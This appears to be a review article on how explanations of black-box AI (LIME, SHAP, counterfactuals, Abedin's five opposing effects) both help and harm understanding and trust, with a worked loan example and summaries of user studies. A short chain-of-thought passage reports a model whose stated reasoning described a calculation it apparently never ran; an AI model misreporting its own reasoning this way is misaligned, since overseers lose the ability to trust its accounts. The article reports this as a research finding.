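# Contradictory effects of explainability in black-box AI systems

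## Black-box models, kinds of explanation and who asks for them

People can see the inputs and outputs of a black-box AI system but cannot readily follow how it gets from one to the other. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field of research that tries to account for the outputs of such systems in terms people understand. An explanation can do good and harm at once. For example, a bank that shows a refused borrower what would have changed its decision may also reveal its lending rule. Opposing effects, or contradictory effects, are benefits and harms that result from the same explanation or disclosure and persist together while the system is in use. They create a tension in which getting more of one effect brings less of another, or more harm to someone. Abedin's *Managing the tension between opposing effects of explainability of artificial intelligence* (2022) reviews the literature and names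 five such effects.

The demand for explanations goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) write in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that one of them, the medical system MYCIN, had a significant explanation component. Expert systems could print a trace of their reasoning, but Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) note in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that developers often found the traces hard to interpret and end users understood little of them.

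### Why a large model is opaque even to its makers

In ordinary software, programmers specify each thing the program does. In machine learning, as Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers choose the model's general design, the learning algorithm and the training data, but the training process sets the parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers can look up every parameter afterwards and still learn little, because the parameters interact nonlinearly, and the effect of each one depends on the values of many others.

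A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of parameters. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Anthropic's researchers had by then found over 30 million features, internal patterns that match concepts a person can recognise, in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, also from 2025, reports that following the steps behind a single answer took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

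Earlier work mostly assumed that a model's neurons mix unrelated concepts, so researchers trained additional networks to separate the concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as the features those networks extract. Researchers can therefore skip that training step when they trace a computation. This does not yet give them a readable account of a whole model, in which Amodei expected to find millions of interacting circuits.

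Opacity also depends on the person. Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, holds that a system is opaque to someone who lacks knowledge of the elements relevant to explaining it. An engineer who wants to repair a lending model needs to know about its internal variables, while a bank teller who enters the data needs to know only what the input and output fields mean. Outsiders face secrecy as well as complexity. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) report in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* that many companies do not disclose even the size or architecture of their models. Developers' average score on a Stanford index of openness fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025.

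### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Transparency is openness about a system's data, design, purpose, performance or code. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model works from the model itself. Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for a system's outputs in terms a given audience understands, often by using a separate method. A bank that published every parameter of a large neural network would be very transparent, but nobody would be able to follow the network any better. If the bank instead used a short scoring rule and kept it confidential, the rule would be interpretable to staff with access to it but not transparent to anyone else.

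Many authors use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and others distinguish them in different ways. Preece and colleagues cite a British parliamentary committee whose expert witnesses used such varied terms that it settled on a fourth, "intelligibility". Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, complained of the confusion and proposed that interpretability is a passive property of a model and explainability an active one, something done to clarify how the model works. But their glossary defines interpretability as the ability to explain, or give meaning, in terms a human understands, which blurs the distinction. They call a model transparent if people can understand it without further explanation. Smith and colleagues use the word much more broadly, to include whether people can see how companies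 design, develop and deploy a system. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), transparency requires understanding the model's mechanism, and interpretability requires understanding its purpose as well. Zhong, in *GFGE*, still found the usage inconsistent in October 2026.

Two studies of "transparency" may have tested different things, such as publishing a model's code and showing a bar chart beside a prediction, so opposite results do not necessarily conflict.

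### A refused loan

An invented example makes the main kinds of explanation easier to compare. Suppose a bank gives each loan applicant a score:

z = 1 + 0.04 × income − 3 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of euros, and the bank approves the loan if the score z is at least 0. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt ratio of 0.6 and 2 missed payments. For this applicant, z = 1 + 1.2 − 1.8 − 1.6 = −1.2, so the bank refuses the loan.

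This formula, which anyone can read, stands in for a model too complex to read. Because the formula is simple, a reader can check each explanation against the rule that produced the decision, which is rarely possible with a real black box.

### The main kinds of explanation

**Interpretable models.** One way to explain a decision is to make it with a model that needs no added explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish three levels of interpretability in such models. At the lowest, a person can analyse mathematically how the model gets from input to output. At the next, a person can also understand each input, parameter and calculation on its own. At the highest, a person can work through the whole model in their head. The loan formula and a short decision tree reach the highest level, and so does a system of simple rules, unless it has too many rules to hold in mind. Lundberg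 and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a model this small is the model itself.

Larger models need post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for an existing model. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the remedy for one complex algorithm is a second one. Post-hoc explanations may be global, describing the model's overall behaviour, or local, describing one decision. Someone whose application was refused usually wants a local explanation.

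**Feature attribution.** These methods give each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works on any model because it only needs to put inputs in and look at what comes out. For the refused applicant it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Make many variants of the application, with some of the inputs changed.
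2. Run each variant through the model and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the variants that are closest to the real application.
4. Fit a simple formula with few terms to these weighted results, and present its weights as the explanation.

In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME looks for a simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches the original model f in the neighbourhood π of the case, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The second term is meant to keep explanations readable, so LIME may return a shorter one that matches f somewhat less well. In one of their illustrations, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

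SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. It starts with the average prediction, as if nothing were known about the applicant. It then reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how far the expected prediction moves at each step, and averages these movements over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of explaining an output as a sum of shares has three properties: the shares add up to the model's output, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model changes in a way that maintains or increases that input's contribution. Exact values require a lot of computation for a large model, so in practice SHAP mostly relies on approximations.

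For a linear formula with independent inputs, the calculation simplifies to weight × (value − average value). If the average applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.4 and 0.5 missed payments, their score is 1.0.

| Input | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 0.04 × (−10) = −0.4 |
| Debt ratio | 0.6 | 0.4 | −3 × 0.2 = −0.6 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −0.8 × 1.5 = −1.2 |

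The three attributions sum to −2.2, the difference between the applicant's score of −1.2 and the average score of 1.0. Missed payments account for more than half of this difference. The attributions depend on the averages with which the applicant is compared. If the average income were 30, the applicant's income would have an attribution of zero, although the formula and the refusal would be the same.

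**Counterfactual explanations.** A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted something a layperson could act on without learning how the algorithm works inside. The refused applicant could receive either of two:

- With no missed payments, the score would have been 0.4 and the bank would have approved the loan.
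- With an income of 60, the score would have been exactly 0, which is just enough.

Both statements are true, but they suggest different actions. In principle, the ideal counterfactual describes the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but Wachter and colleagues concede that the smallest change is not always the most helpful and that several varied counterfactuals may serve better. How helpful a counterfactual is depends partly on whether the person can change the input. Nobody can undo a missed payment, and few people can double their income. Whoever writes the explanation therefore has to choose which of the true statements to give.

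**Examples.** Another way to explain a decision is to show similar cases. Preece and colleagues illustrate this with a system that detects traffic congestion in photographs. The new image appears beside two from the training data, one that the system rated slightly less likely to show congestion and one slightly more likely. A loan officer could likewise look at earlier applicants with nearly the same figures, some of whom got the loan. Specialists in a subject tend to favour this kind of explanation, perhaps because they already reason from cases.

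Many language models write out steps, called a **chain of thought**, before their final answer. These steps read like an explanation and don't require a second algorithm to produce. Their fluency helps make them plausible, meaning convincing to people, but doesn't show that they are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what produced the output. Fortune (2025) reported that, in one case, Anthropic's researchers found no internal evidence that a model had run a calculation that the model's output described it as having run.

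Practitioners have far more methods to choose from than these. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of the field, reports a survey whose 34 responses covered six classes of explanation and 40 distinct methods. Of the respondents, 23.5% said they had not known which method to choose.

### Why people want explanations, and which people

Adadi and Berrada's survey *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) gives four reasons for wanting explanations, which Abedin uses. The bank may need to justify refusing a loan. It may want to control the system by finding its weak points early enough to deal with them. Its engineers can improve the model more easily if they know how it reached a wrong score. And people may discover something new, such as a sign of financial trouble that no loan officer had noticed.

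Most of the purposes on this list are those of someone who runs the system. Wachter and colleagues started instead from the person being judged, who needs to understand the decision, have grounds to contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result next time. Martens and colleagues add a purpose that suits the seller, which is to increase acceptance of the system. Unlike the other purposes, this one can be served as well by a misleading explanation as by an accurate one.

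A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in a system. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sorted stakeholders into five groups. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) used the same groups in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, which collects each group's wishes from more than 100 publications.

| Stakeholder | In the loan example | What they need from an explanation |
|---|---|---|
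| Developers | Engineers who build and maintain the model | Help in finding errors and improving accuracy |
| Owners | The bank's managers | Assurance that the system complies with the law and that people will accept it |
| Expert users | The loan officer | Usable information beside the score, and a sense of when to trust it |
| Affected people | The applicant | The reason for the decision, a way to judge its fairness, and grounds to contest it or a way to change the outcome |
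| Regulators | The financial supervisor | Evidence of lawful and fair treatment, and of who is accountable |

The groups overlap, since a loan officer may also apply for a loan. The table leaves out the past borrowers whose records were used to train the model, whom Zednik counts as a separate group. They may never ask for an explanation, but they have an interest in what explanations reveal to other people. Langer and colleagues also warn that most of the publications they collected asserted that explanations would meet these needs without testing it.

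More recent evidence suggests that current transparency practices serve some groups better than others. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026. Only 28% of the end users said that these practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The three groups wanted much the same things, above all accuracy and privacy, and rated most features about equally important, but they differed in what they could find. Of the end users, 29% knew of or had used system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its limits, compared with 73% of the builders. This gap between end users and builders is wide and appears in most of the features surveyed. The policymakers' figures are the least reliable because the researchers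 recruited many of them through personal contacts.

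## The review that identified five opposing effects

Abedin, a business researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, thought that most recent studies either promoted explainability or criticised its counterproductive effects. Abedin therefore gathered both kinds of claim from one body of papers and proposed ways for organisations to handle the conflict between them.

### From 50,496 search results to 39 papers

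In March 2020 Abedin searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for works that combined "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with any word beginning with "interpret", "understand", "explain" or "transparen". The search returned 50,496 results, of which 4,993 were English-language journal articles published since 2010 in information systems, computer science or business. Screening the titles reduced these to 398, and screening the abstracts reduced them to 31. Abedin then found eight more papers by following citations, for a total of 39.

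Abedin and a research assistant screened the papers independently, and Abedin measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always agree. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.6 means they agreed on 80% of the papers. The two screeners' kappa was 0.6 for titles, 0.7 for abstracts and 0.6 for full texts, all above the 0.4 that Abedin considered acceptable. These figures measure agreement only on which papers to include. Abedin gives no measure of agreement for sorting the papers' contents into effects, which is more subjective, so a second reader might not have arrived at the same five.

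### What counts as an opposing effect

Abedin took the criteria from a 2011 theory of paradox in organisations by the management scholars Wendy Smith and Marianne Lewis. Opposing effects must:

- be interrelated but compete with each other;
- exist at the same time and be able to continue;
- belong to a single whole, in this case the AI system;
- seem logical in isolation but inconsistent when set side by side.

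The refused loan can meet all four. Each counterfactual explanation the bank gives helps an applicant but also reveals a little of the lending rule. Telling people how they could qualify and keeping the lending rule secret are both sensible policies, but the bank cannot fully follow both. A software fault that shows applicants the wrong explanation does not count, because the harm ends when engineers fix the fault.

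### The five effects

Abedin calls the five effects comprehensibility, conduct, confidentiality, completeness and confidence in AI, or the "5Cs". Most of these labels name an area in which something can go well or badly. Only for confidence does Abedin's short definition set two opposite results against each other, overconfidence and mistrust. Restated as pairs, the effects look like this:

| Effect | Benefit | Harm that comes with it |
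|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Some people can follow a decision | The same explanation confuses people with other knowledge or needs |
| Conduct | People can see how the system behaves and mistrust it less | The demand for explanations may rule out a more accurate model or discourage innovation |
| Confidentiality | Outsiders can check the system | Rivals can copy it, and attackers can manipulate it |
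| Completeness | People can foresee and prevent some harmful behaviour | They may take a partial account for a full one and miss other dangers |
| Confidence in AI | People use a system that deserves it | They stop questioning its outputs, or the explanation makes them distrust a good system |

Much of Abedin's discussion of comprehensibility is about what "explanation" means. Some researchers want explanations to be both accurate and understandable. Others, such as the computer scientist Tim Miller, stress that people judge a machine's explanation with the same social expectations and biases they apply to one another. Harm arises when an explanation that suits a developer or specialist reaches a layperson who cannot use it, not from the disagreement over definitions itself.

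Abedin uses "conduct" to mean performance. Abedin describes the tension between performance and explainability as seemingly natural, but also cites researchers who deny that complex models are always more accurate, particularly when the data are well structured and the inputs are informative.

In discussing confidentiality, Abedin imagines a company that has spent years developing an algorithm and finds that disclosing even basic information about its inputs and outputs gives away some of that work. Attackers look for the smallest change to an input that alters the output, and a counterfactual explanation gives a refused applicant much the same information. But disclosure can also help defenders improve the system's security, and secrecy can shelter abuses of power.

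Completeness is the hardest of the five to describe as a pair of opposing effects. Abedin borrows the idea from an argument about the limits of formal logic and defines it as the absence of any possible use of a machine beyond its design requirements. Developers want to be sure that a system cannot reach a dangerous state, but they may not recognise every such state in advance, and people can understand only part of a complex model. This is mainly a limit on what explanations can achieve, and it becomes an opposing effect only if a partial explanation also gives people false assurance.

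Abedin draws on the philosopher Wolter Pieters's distinction between trust and confidence. People who trust a system have compared its risks with those of the alternatives, while people who are merely confident in it use it without considering alternatives. An explanation meant to build trust has to open the black box to some extent, but one meant to build confidence can reassure people without opening it. Abedin warns that overconfident people tend to "hide behind the computer" and assume that its outputs are correct.

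### Contingency theory and six ways to manage the tensions

Abedin's proposals rest on contingency theory, a management theory that grew out of research on leadership in the 1960s. According to this theory, there is no single best way to run an organisation. A method works well if it fits the task and the surroundings, including conditions the organisation cannot control. This implies that a company might reasonably give up some explainability for performance and secrecy, while a non-profit health organisation might put confidence in the system first.

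Abedin proposes six ways of managing the tensions:

1. Pragmatism means asking for an explanation when the task and its possible damage call for one, and doing without it when little is at stake.
2. Contextualisation means fitting the explanation to the field, the task and what the user can do and expects.
3. Cohabitation of human and AI agency means making clear how responsibility for a decision is divided between people and the system.
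4. Metrics and standards would let organisations measure how well explanations work and compare methods.
5. Regulatory and ethical principles would set out what people may expect from a system and what its owner must disclose.
6. Emerging technical solutions include confining a system to a limited environment where it can do no harm, recording decisions on a blockchain (a shared ledger that is hard to alter), and using fuzzy systems, which reason with degrees of truth.

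This framework centres on context, but Abedin links the six proposals as a group to the five effects as a group and does not say in detail which proposal eases which tension. A bank worried about leaking its lending rule learns that context matters, but not how much to tell an applicant. Two of the proposals, confining a system and deciding that a low-risk task needs no explanation, partly avoid the problem, because the organisation gives up some of the benefits of explaining to escape the harms.

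The choice of theory also limits what the review can establish. Abedin chose contingency theory because it assumes that no best solution exists. The review's conclusion that there is no universal or best way to make AI explainable may be right, but the theory already assumed it.

### How far the evidence supports the scheme

Most of the 39 papers are conceptual articles or surveys. Such papers can show that researchers expect an effect, but not how often it occurs or how large it is. One of the few that report experiments, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, bears directly on whether a clearer model helps people notice its mistakes, but Abedin mentions it only in a passage on metrics. Three of Abedin's listed key sources for the five effects are not among the 39 papers. One of these, listed for both conduct and completeness, is the technical paper that introduced AlphaGo, a program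 that plays the board game Go.

The literature was also young, with 33 of the 39 papers dating from 2018 or later. Abedin writes that more than 80% date from "2018 or earlier", but this is apparently a slip. The search took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the review could not consider chatbots that explain their own answers in fluent prose.

The five categories overlap, so a single design choice can affect three of them. Shortening an explanation may make it easier to follow but less complete, and readers who follow it easily may become too confident in the system. Conduct differs from the others because the loss of accuracy comes from choosing a simpler model, before anyone reads an explanation. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) point out in *Implementing Responsible AI* that a post-hoc explanation leaves the original model's accuracy unchanged. But the explanation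 may not reflect what that model does.

Sanderson and colleagues catalogue ten interactions among six aims: accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. Unlike Abedin's list, theirs treats fairness as a separate aim. It also allows for interactions in which both aims benefit. Openness about a system may reveal unfair treatment of a group and create pressure to correct it, but it may also help someone exploit the system.

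### What later reviews add

Experiments with users have since become much more common. In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li, Peters and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 of them. In May 2025, they searched 20 leading journals and conferences in information systems and human-computer interaction and found 853 papers, of which 74 met their criteria. They found 33 more by following citations.

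Reinhard and colleagues organise the results using a model from 1970s psychology with four steps: stimulus, organism, response and consequence. In the loan example, the stimulus is the explanation beside the applicant's score. The "organism" step covers what happens in the loan officer's mind, such as understanding, trust or mental strain. The response is what the officer does, such as accepting the recommendation, and the consequence is a good or bad loan. An explanation can help at one step and fail at the next. It can also improve the officer's understanding of the system without increasing their trust in it.

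The review also records how many experiments measured each outcome. Many measured several. The last column below gives the nearest of Abedin's effects.

| What the experiments measured | Number of studies | Nearest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 51 | Confidence |
| Acceptance of its advice | 37 | Confidence |
| Recognition of its errors | 7 | Confidence |
| Performance on the task | 35 | Conduct |
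| Understanding of the system | 19 | Comprehensibility |
| Mental effort | 15 | Comprehensibility |
| Whether the explanation gave enough information | 9 | Completeness |
| Privacy or secrecy | No category | Confidentiality |

These studies match Abedin's category of conduct only loosely, because they measured how well people did with a system's help, while Abedin was mainly concerned with the system's own performance. Confidence has by far the most data, but much of it concerns how people feel about a system or whether they accept its advice. Accepting more advice is good only if the advice is right, so the seven studies of error recognition are more direct evidence about overconfidence than the 51 on trust.

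The results conflict on trust, acceptance and performance. Reinhard and colleagues report a pattern close to Abedin's idea of an opposing effect. In some experiments, explanations raised people's overall performance but made them worse at spotting errors. It is much less clear whether such effects persist, as Abedin's criteria require. Many of the experiments used mock-ups instead of working systems, and the reviewers found no research on how the results of using a system change people's views of it over time. They also avoid inferring direct causation from their synthesis. In *Theorizing Explanations*, Herz and Klesel (2026) reviewed 44 information-systems studies with human participants because, in their view, a lack of theory makes it hard for the field to build on earlier results.

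*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews arguments for and against requiring explanations from medical AI. Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 and analysed 34 publications, including only those that gave reasons for their position. They found no consensus and no trend over time.

Blackman and Veerapen trace much of the dispute to two authors. Alex John London holds that accuracy matters more than explainability, since doctors already prescribe effective drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. Luciano Floridi would add explainability to the four established principles of medical ethics: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Blackman and Veerapen sort the arguments into nine themes and state each one as a conflict. Their themes of performance and trust correspond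 to Abedin's categories of conduct and confidence. Informed consent, justice, liability and the law have no separate category in Abedin's scheme.

These conflicts are often between two routes to the same goal. On trust, for example, one side wants reasons for each output, while the other is satisfied if developers are open about how they built and tested the tool. A hospital that accepts the second view may not need to explain individual outputs, and would then avoid some of the harms of explanations. Blackman and Veerapen lean towards that view wherever a clinician makes the final decision, and complain that many arguments for explainability are based on the assumption that a black-box tool decides alone. They compare the tool's diagnosis to one that doctors reach by ruling out everything else, which patients already accept as a basis for treatment.

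The review argues that the explainable algorithms for a task are a subset of all the algorithms for it, so the best explainable one can perform as well as the best overall but never better. This doesn't show that requiring an explanation would worsen performance in practice, because the loss in performance could be zero and a hospital can choose only among the tools available to it.

Neither review has a category for confidentiality. Reinhard and colleagues collected experiments on people who receive explanations. These experiments would not detect harm to the company that owns the model or to someone whose records helped train it, so the absence of confidentiality from their results is not evidence against that part of Abedin's scheme.

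Abedin assumes that organisations can manage these tensions. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption for post-hoc explanations of neural networks, including large language models. They argue that if a second model matched a black box completely, people could read the second model and the first would no longer be a black box, so any explanation of a real black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts test and certify what a system does.

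Their argument works best against explanations that claim to reproduce the whole model. It is exactly true that the refused applicant would have got the loan if they had missed no payments, and the bank can confirm this by running the altered application through the model. But this explanation doesn't reveal the rest of the lending rule.

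## Understanding: when explanations inform and when they confuse

How much an accurate explanation improves understanding depends on how much the reader can take in and what they need to do with it. Cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, becomes a problem when it exceeds the capacity of working memory, which by a common estimate holds about four items at a time. Cognitive fit is the match between the form of information and the task. A list of the model's weights suits a loan officer who wants to recalculate a score, but is less useful to one who needs to notice that an applicant's income has an extra zero.

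Researchers measure felt understanding by asking people whether they understand a system, and tested understanding by giving them a task that requires understanding, such as predicting the system's next output. An explanation can improve either one without improving the other.

### Visible weights and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 online participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that calculated each price as a weighted sum, much like the loan formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. In the main comparison, the researchers varied only whether the model used two inputs or eight and whether participants could see the weights.

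For each apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The gap between the guess and the prediction measures tested understanding. People who saw the two weights of the simpler model had the smallest gap. People who saw all eight weights had the largest, larger even than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result.

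The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its estimate was too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this estimate less than those who could not, although the weight responsible for the mistake was on their screens.

The second experiment scaled the prices down to typical American levels and found the same effect. The researchers suspected that the weights had overloaded people, who then failed to notice the odd mix of rooms. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants estimated all the prices themselves before learning there was a model. Those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them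 it made essentially no difference whether the weights were visible.

Both remedies left the weights visible, and the note added more to read, so what people noticed seems to have mattered more than how much information they had. The weights were suited to predicting the model's estimates but not to judging an unusual apartment. However, the evidence on mistakes comes from laypeople and mainly from one invented apartment. In the first two experiments, which used a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, showing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's estimate.

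### A theory of overload

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose a theory of why explanations help up to a point and then do harm. Reading an explanation leads people to question their own judgement, which takes up working memory. Once the load exceeds their capacity, they feel less in control of the decision, and eventually they stop using the system. A formula gives the trend in this sense of control:

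trend = 0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

Here I is the amount of information, from 0 to 5. The trend is positive when I is small and turns negative at about 1.53. People stop using the system when their sense of control falls to a boundary, which is lower for those with more working memory. The theory predicts that someone with a working memory capacity of four items who receives information at level 4 will stop after about 25 minutes on average.

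Margondai and Mouloua simulated thousands of users with the equations and tested no human participants. The simulated users behaved as the equations predict, which checks the mathematics but does not show that real people behave this way. The result that a moderate amount of information is best was built into the simulation, because they chose a formula for decision quality that rises and then falls, and set other parameters to reproduce the same pattern.

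Their published results also disagree with that formula, which is quality = 10 × I × exp(−0.04 × I²):

| Amount of information | Quality according to the formula | Quality as published |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 20.9 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 21.1 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 2.3 |

The formula peaks at about 3.5, but the published figures peak at 2, the amount Margondai and Mouloua recommend. Even under their best policy, which adjusts the information to the user's state, 47% of simulated users gave up, compared with 10% of those who received no explanations.

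The human studies that Margondai and Mouloua cite give the theory limited support. They say a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues found that performance rises and then falls as transparency increases. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, say the same paper found something different, a trade-off between how highly people rate a system and how well they perform with it. Margondai and Mouloua also cite a 2021 paper by Wanner and colleagues as showing that physicians' performance was 55% with explanations of a whole model and 81–87% with explanations of single cases. Even if these figures are right, they compare two kinds of explanation, not increasing amounts of one kind.

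Overload is still a plausible explanation for why people did so badly with eight visible weights, but it less easily explains why a note that gave people more to read helped them. An experiment now under way varies the complexity of explanations and measures participants' working memory.

### Feeling able to predict a system

Schuff and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system seems to its users. Users rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7. In one of their two studies, 200 people used a program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They first studied 20 reviews, half of which the program had labelled wrongly. Some participants also saw how important each word had been, shown by highlighting or in a bar chart. All participants then predicted the program's labels for new sentences.

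Participants who saw highlighting felt better able to predict the program's labels than those who saw bar charts, although both formats showed the same values. The format made no significant difference to how well they actually predicted the labels. When the researchers added random noise to the program's calculations, participants predicted its labels less accurately but felt just as able to do so.

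The overall correlation between how well people felt they could predict the program and how well they did in the test was only 0.05. But after allowing for other factors, such as trust, Schuff and colleagues found that people who felt more able to predict the program were moderately better at it. People who trusted the program more were worse at predicting it. Each version of the program had only 25 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from explanations.

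One possible reason for the mismatch is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something in detail until they have to explain it. Anyone can tell whether a restaurant review is positive, and participants may have mistaken this ability for knowledge of how the program works.

### Professionals who misread the charts

People who build models can make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether someone had a high income. Some had SHAP charts, and others had charts of an interpretable model that adds up a separate effect for each input. The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the charts showed a spike in predicted income at that age.

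Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong with the ages. On average, participants recognised 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant could not say why age 38 had such a positive influence but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". The spike in the chart did reflect what the model had learned, but participants had to suspect for themselves that the data were at fault.

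Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but about as confident that the explanations were reasonable. Few people in either group voiced suspicion about the data, the model or the charts. The type of chart mattered more for comprehension. People read the interpretable model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less mental effort.

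A later experiment suggests that having ready-made charts can itself reduce understanding. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners questions about similar data. Those with ready-made charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as those who had to find or write code to examine the model, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Some of the time difference may be due to the coding they didn't have to do, but that would not explain the lower accuracy. The researchers attribute it to bounded rationality, the tendency of people with limited time and attention to settle for an answer that seems good enough.

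Interactive tools, which were meant to encourage more careful thought, did not lead to more accurate answers either, and participants found them harder to use. People who were less confident and more sceptical tended to answer more accurately.

### Explanations that change what people attend to

Explanations can also change how people think about the task itself. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a 2023 study by Bauer and colleagues in *Information Systems Research*, found that explanations of individual predictions changed how people processed information and approached a task. People revised their understanding of the task only when the explanations confirmed what they already believed. For example, a loan officer who gives too much weight to income might give it even more after an explanation that stresses income, and learn nothing from one that stresses missed payments.

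The experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know* found a different effect. The first involved 149 German estate agents, some of whom saw SHAP charts of how each input affected an AI system's price estimates in general. For each of four apartments, the agents then chose whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the system, without seeing its estimate.

The charts improved the agents' understanding of their own limits but not of the system. Agents who saw no charts overestimated their own accuracy by 43.3 percentage points on average, compared with 29.3 for those who saw them. The overestimate shrank because the agents became less confident; their pricing did not improve significantly. They were no better at predicting the system's estimates, and the charts did not change how they weighed an apartment's features. But they were better at judging which apartments to leave to the system,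 so the combined estimates were more accurate, though still worse than the system's alone.

In the second experiment, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Explanations reduced their average overestimate from 11.8 to 4.2 percentage points. Confidence fell mainly among people who thought the system's reasoning differed from their own. It fell from 67.5% to 61.0% on loans that people usually misjudged, and from 69.8% to 66.2% on easier loans, which people in an earlier test had judged correctly about 80% of the time. Explanations therefore made people slightly too doubtful about loans they were good at judging.

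In Bauer's study, people learned from agreement with the system, whereas here they learned from disagreement. *Knowing (Not) to Know* suggests that an overview of a model may make people notice things they had overlooked, while repeated explanations of single cases may reinforce their existing approach. The studies also differed in that Bauer's participants received the system's advice and made the decision themselves, so the type of explanation may not be the cause of the different results.

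### Shorter, contrastive and varied explanations

Contrastive explanations can reduce the load by covering only why a system took one action instead of a particular alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that fetches its own staff card on the way to getting coffee. A full explanation of this step has six parts, including the agent's preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. Someone who asks why the agent did not borrow a colleague's card needs only two: its own card was available, and it preferred to use that one.

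Winikoff compared full, contrastive and no explanations in an experiment with 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. Median trust in the drone was 3.67 with contrastive explanations and 3.17 with full ones. Contrastive explanations made participants feel they understood the system better in only one of six scenarios, and the experiment did not test whether participants could predict what the robot or drone would do.

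Winikoff concludes that full explanations reduced trust compared with giving none, but the difference was not statistically significant. There is better evidence that full explanations reduced people's belief that the system had acted correctly, which happened in two of the six scenarios. Participants preferred the shorter, contrastive explanations in two scenarios and the full ones in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know. A contrastive explanation fits the task only if it addresses the alternative the person has in mind.

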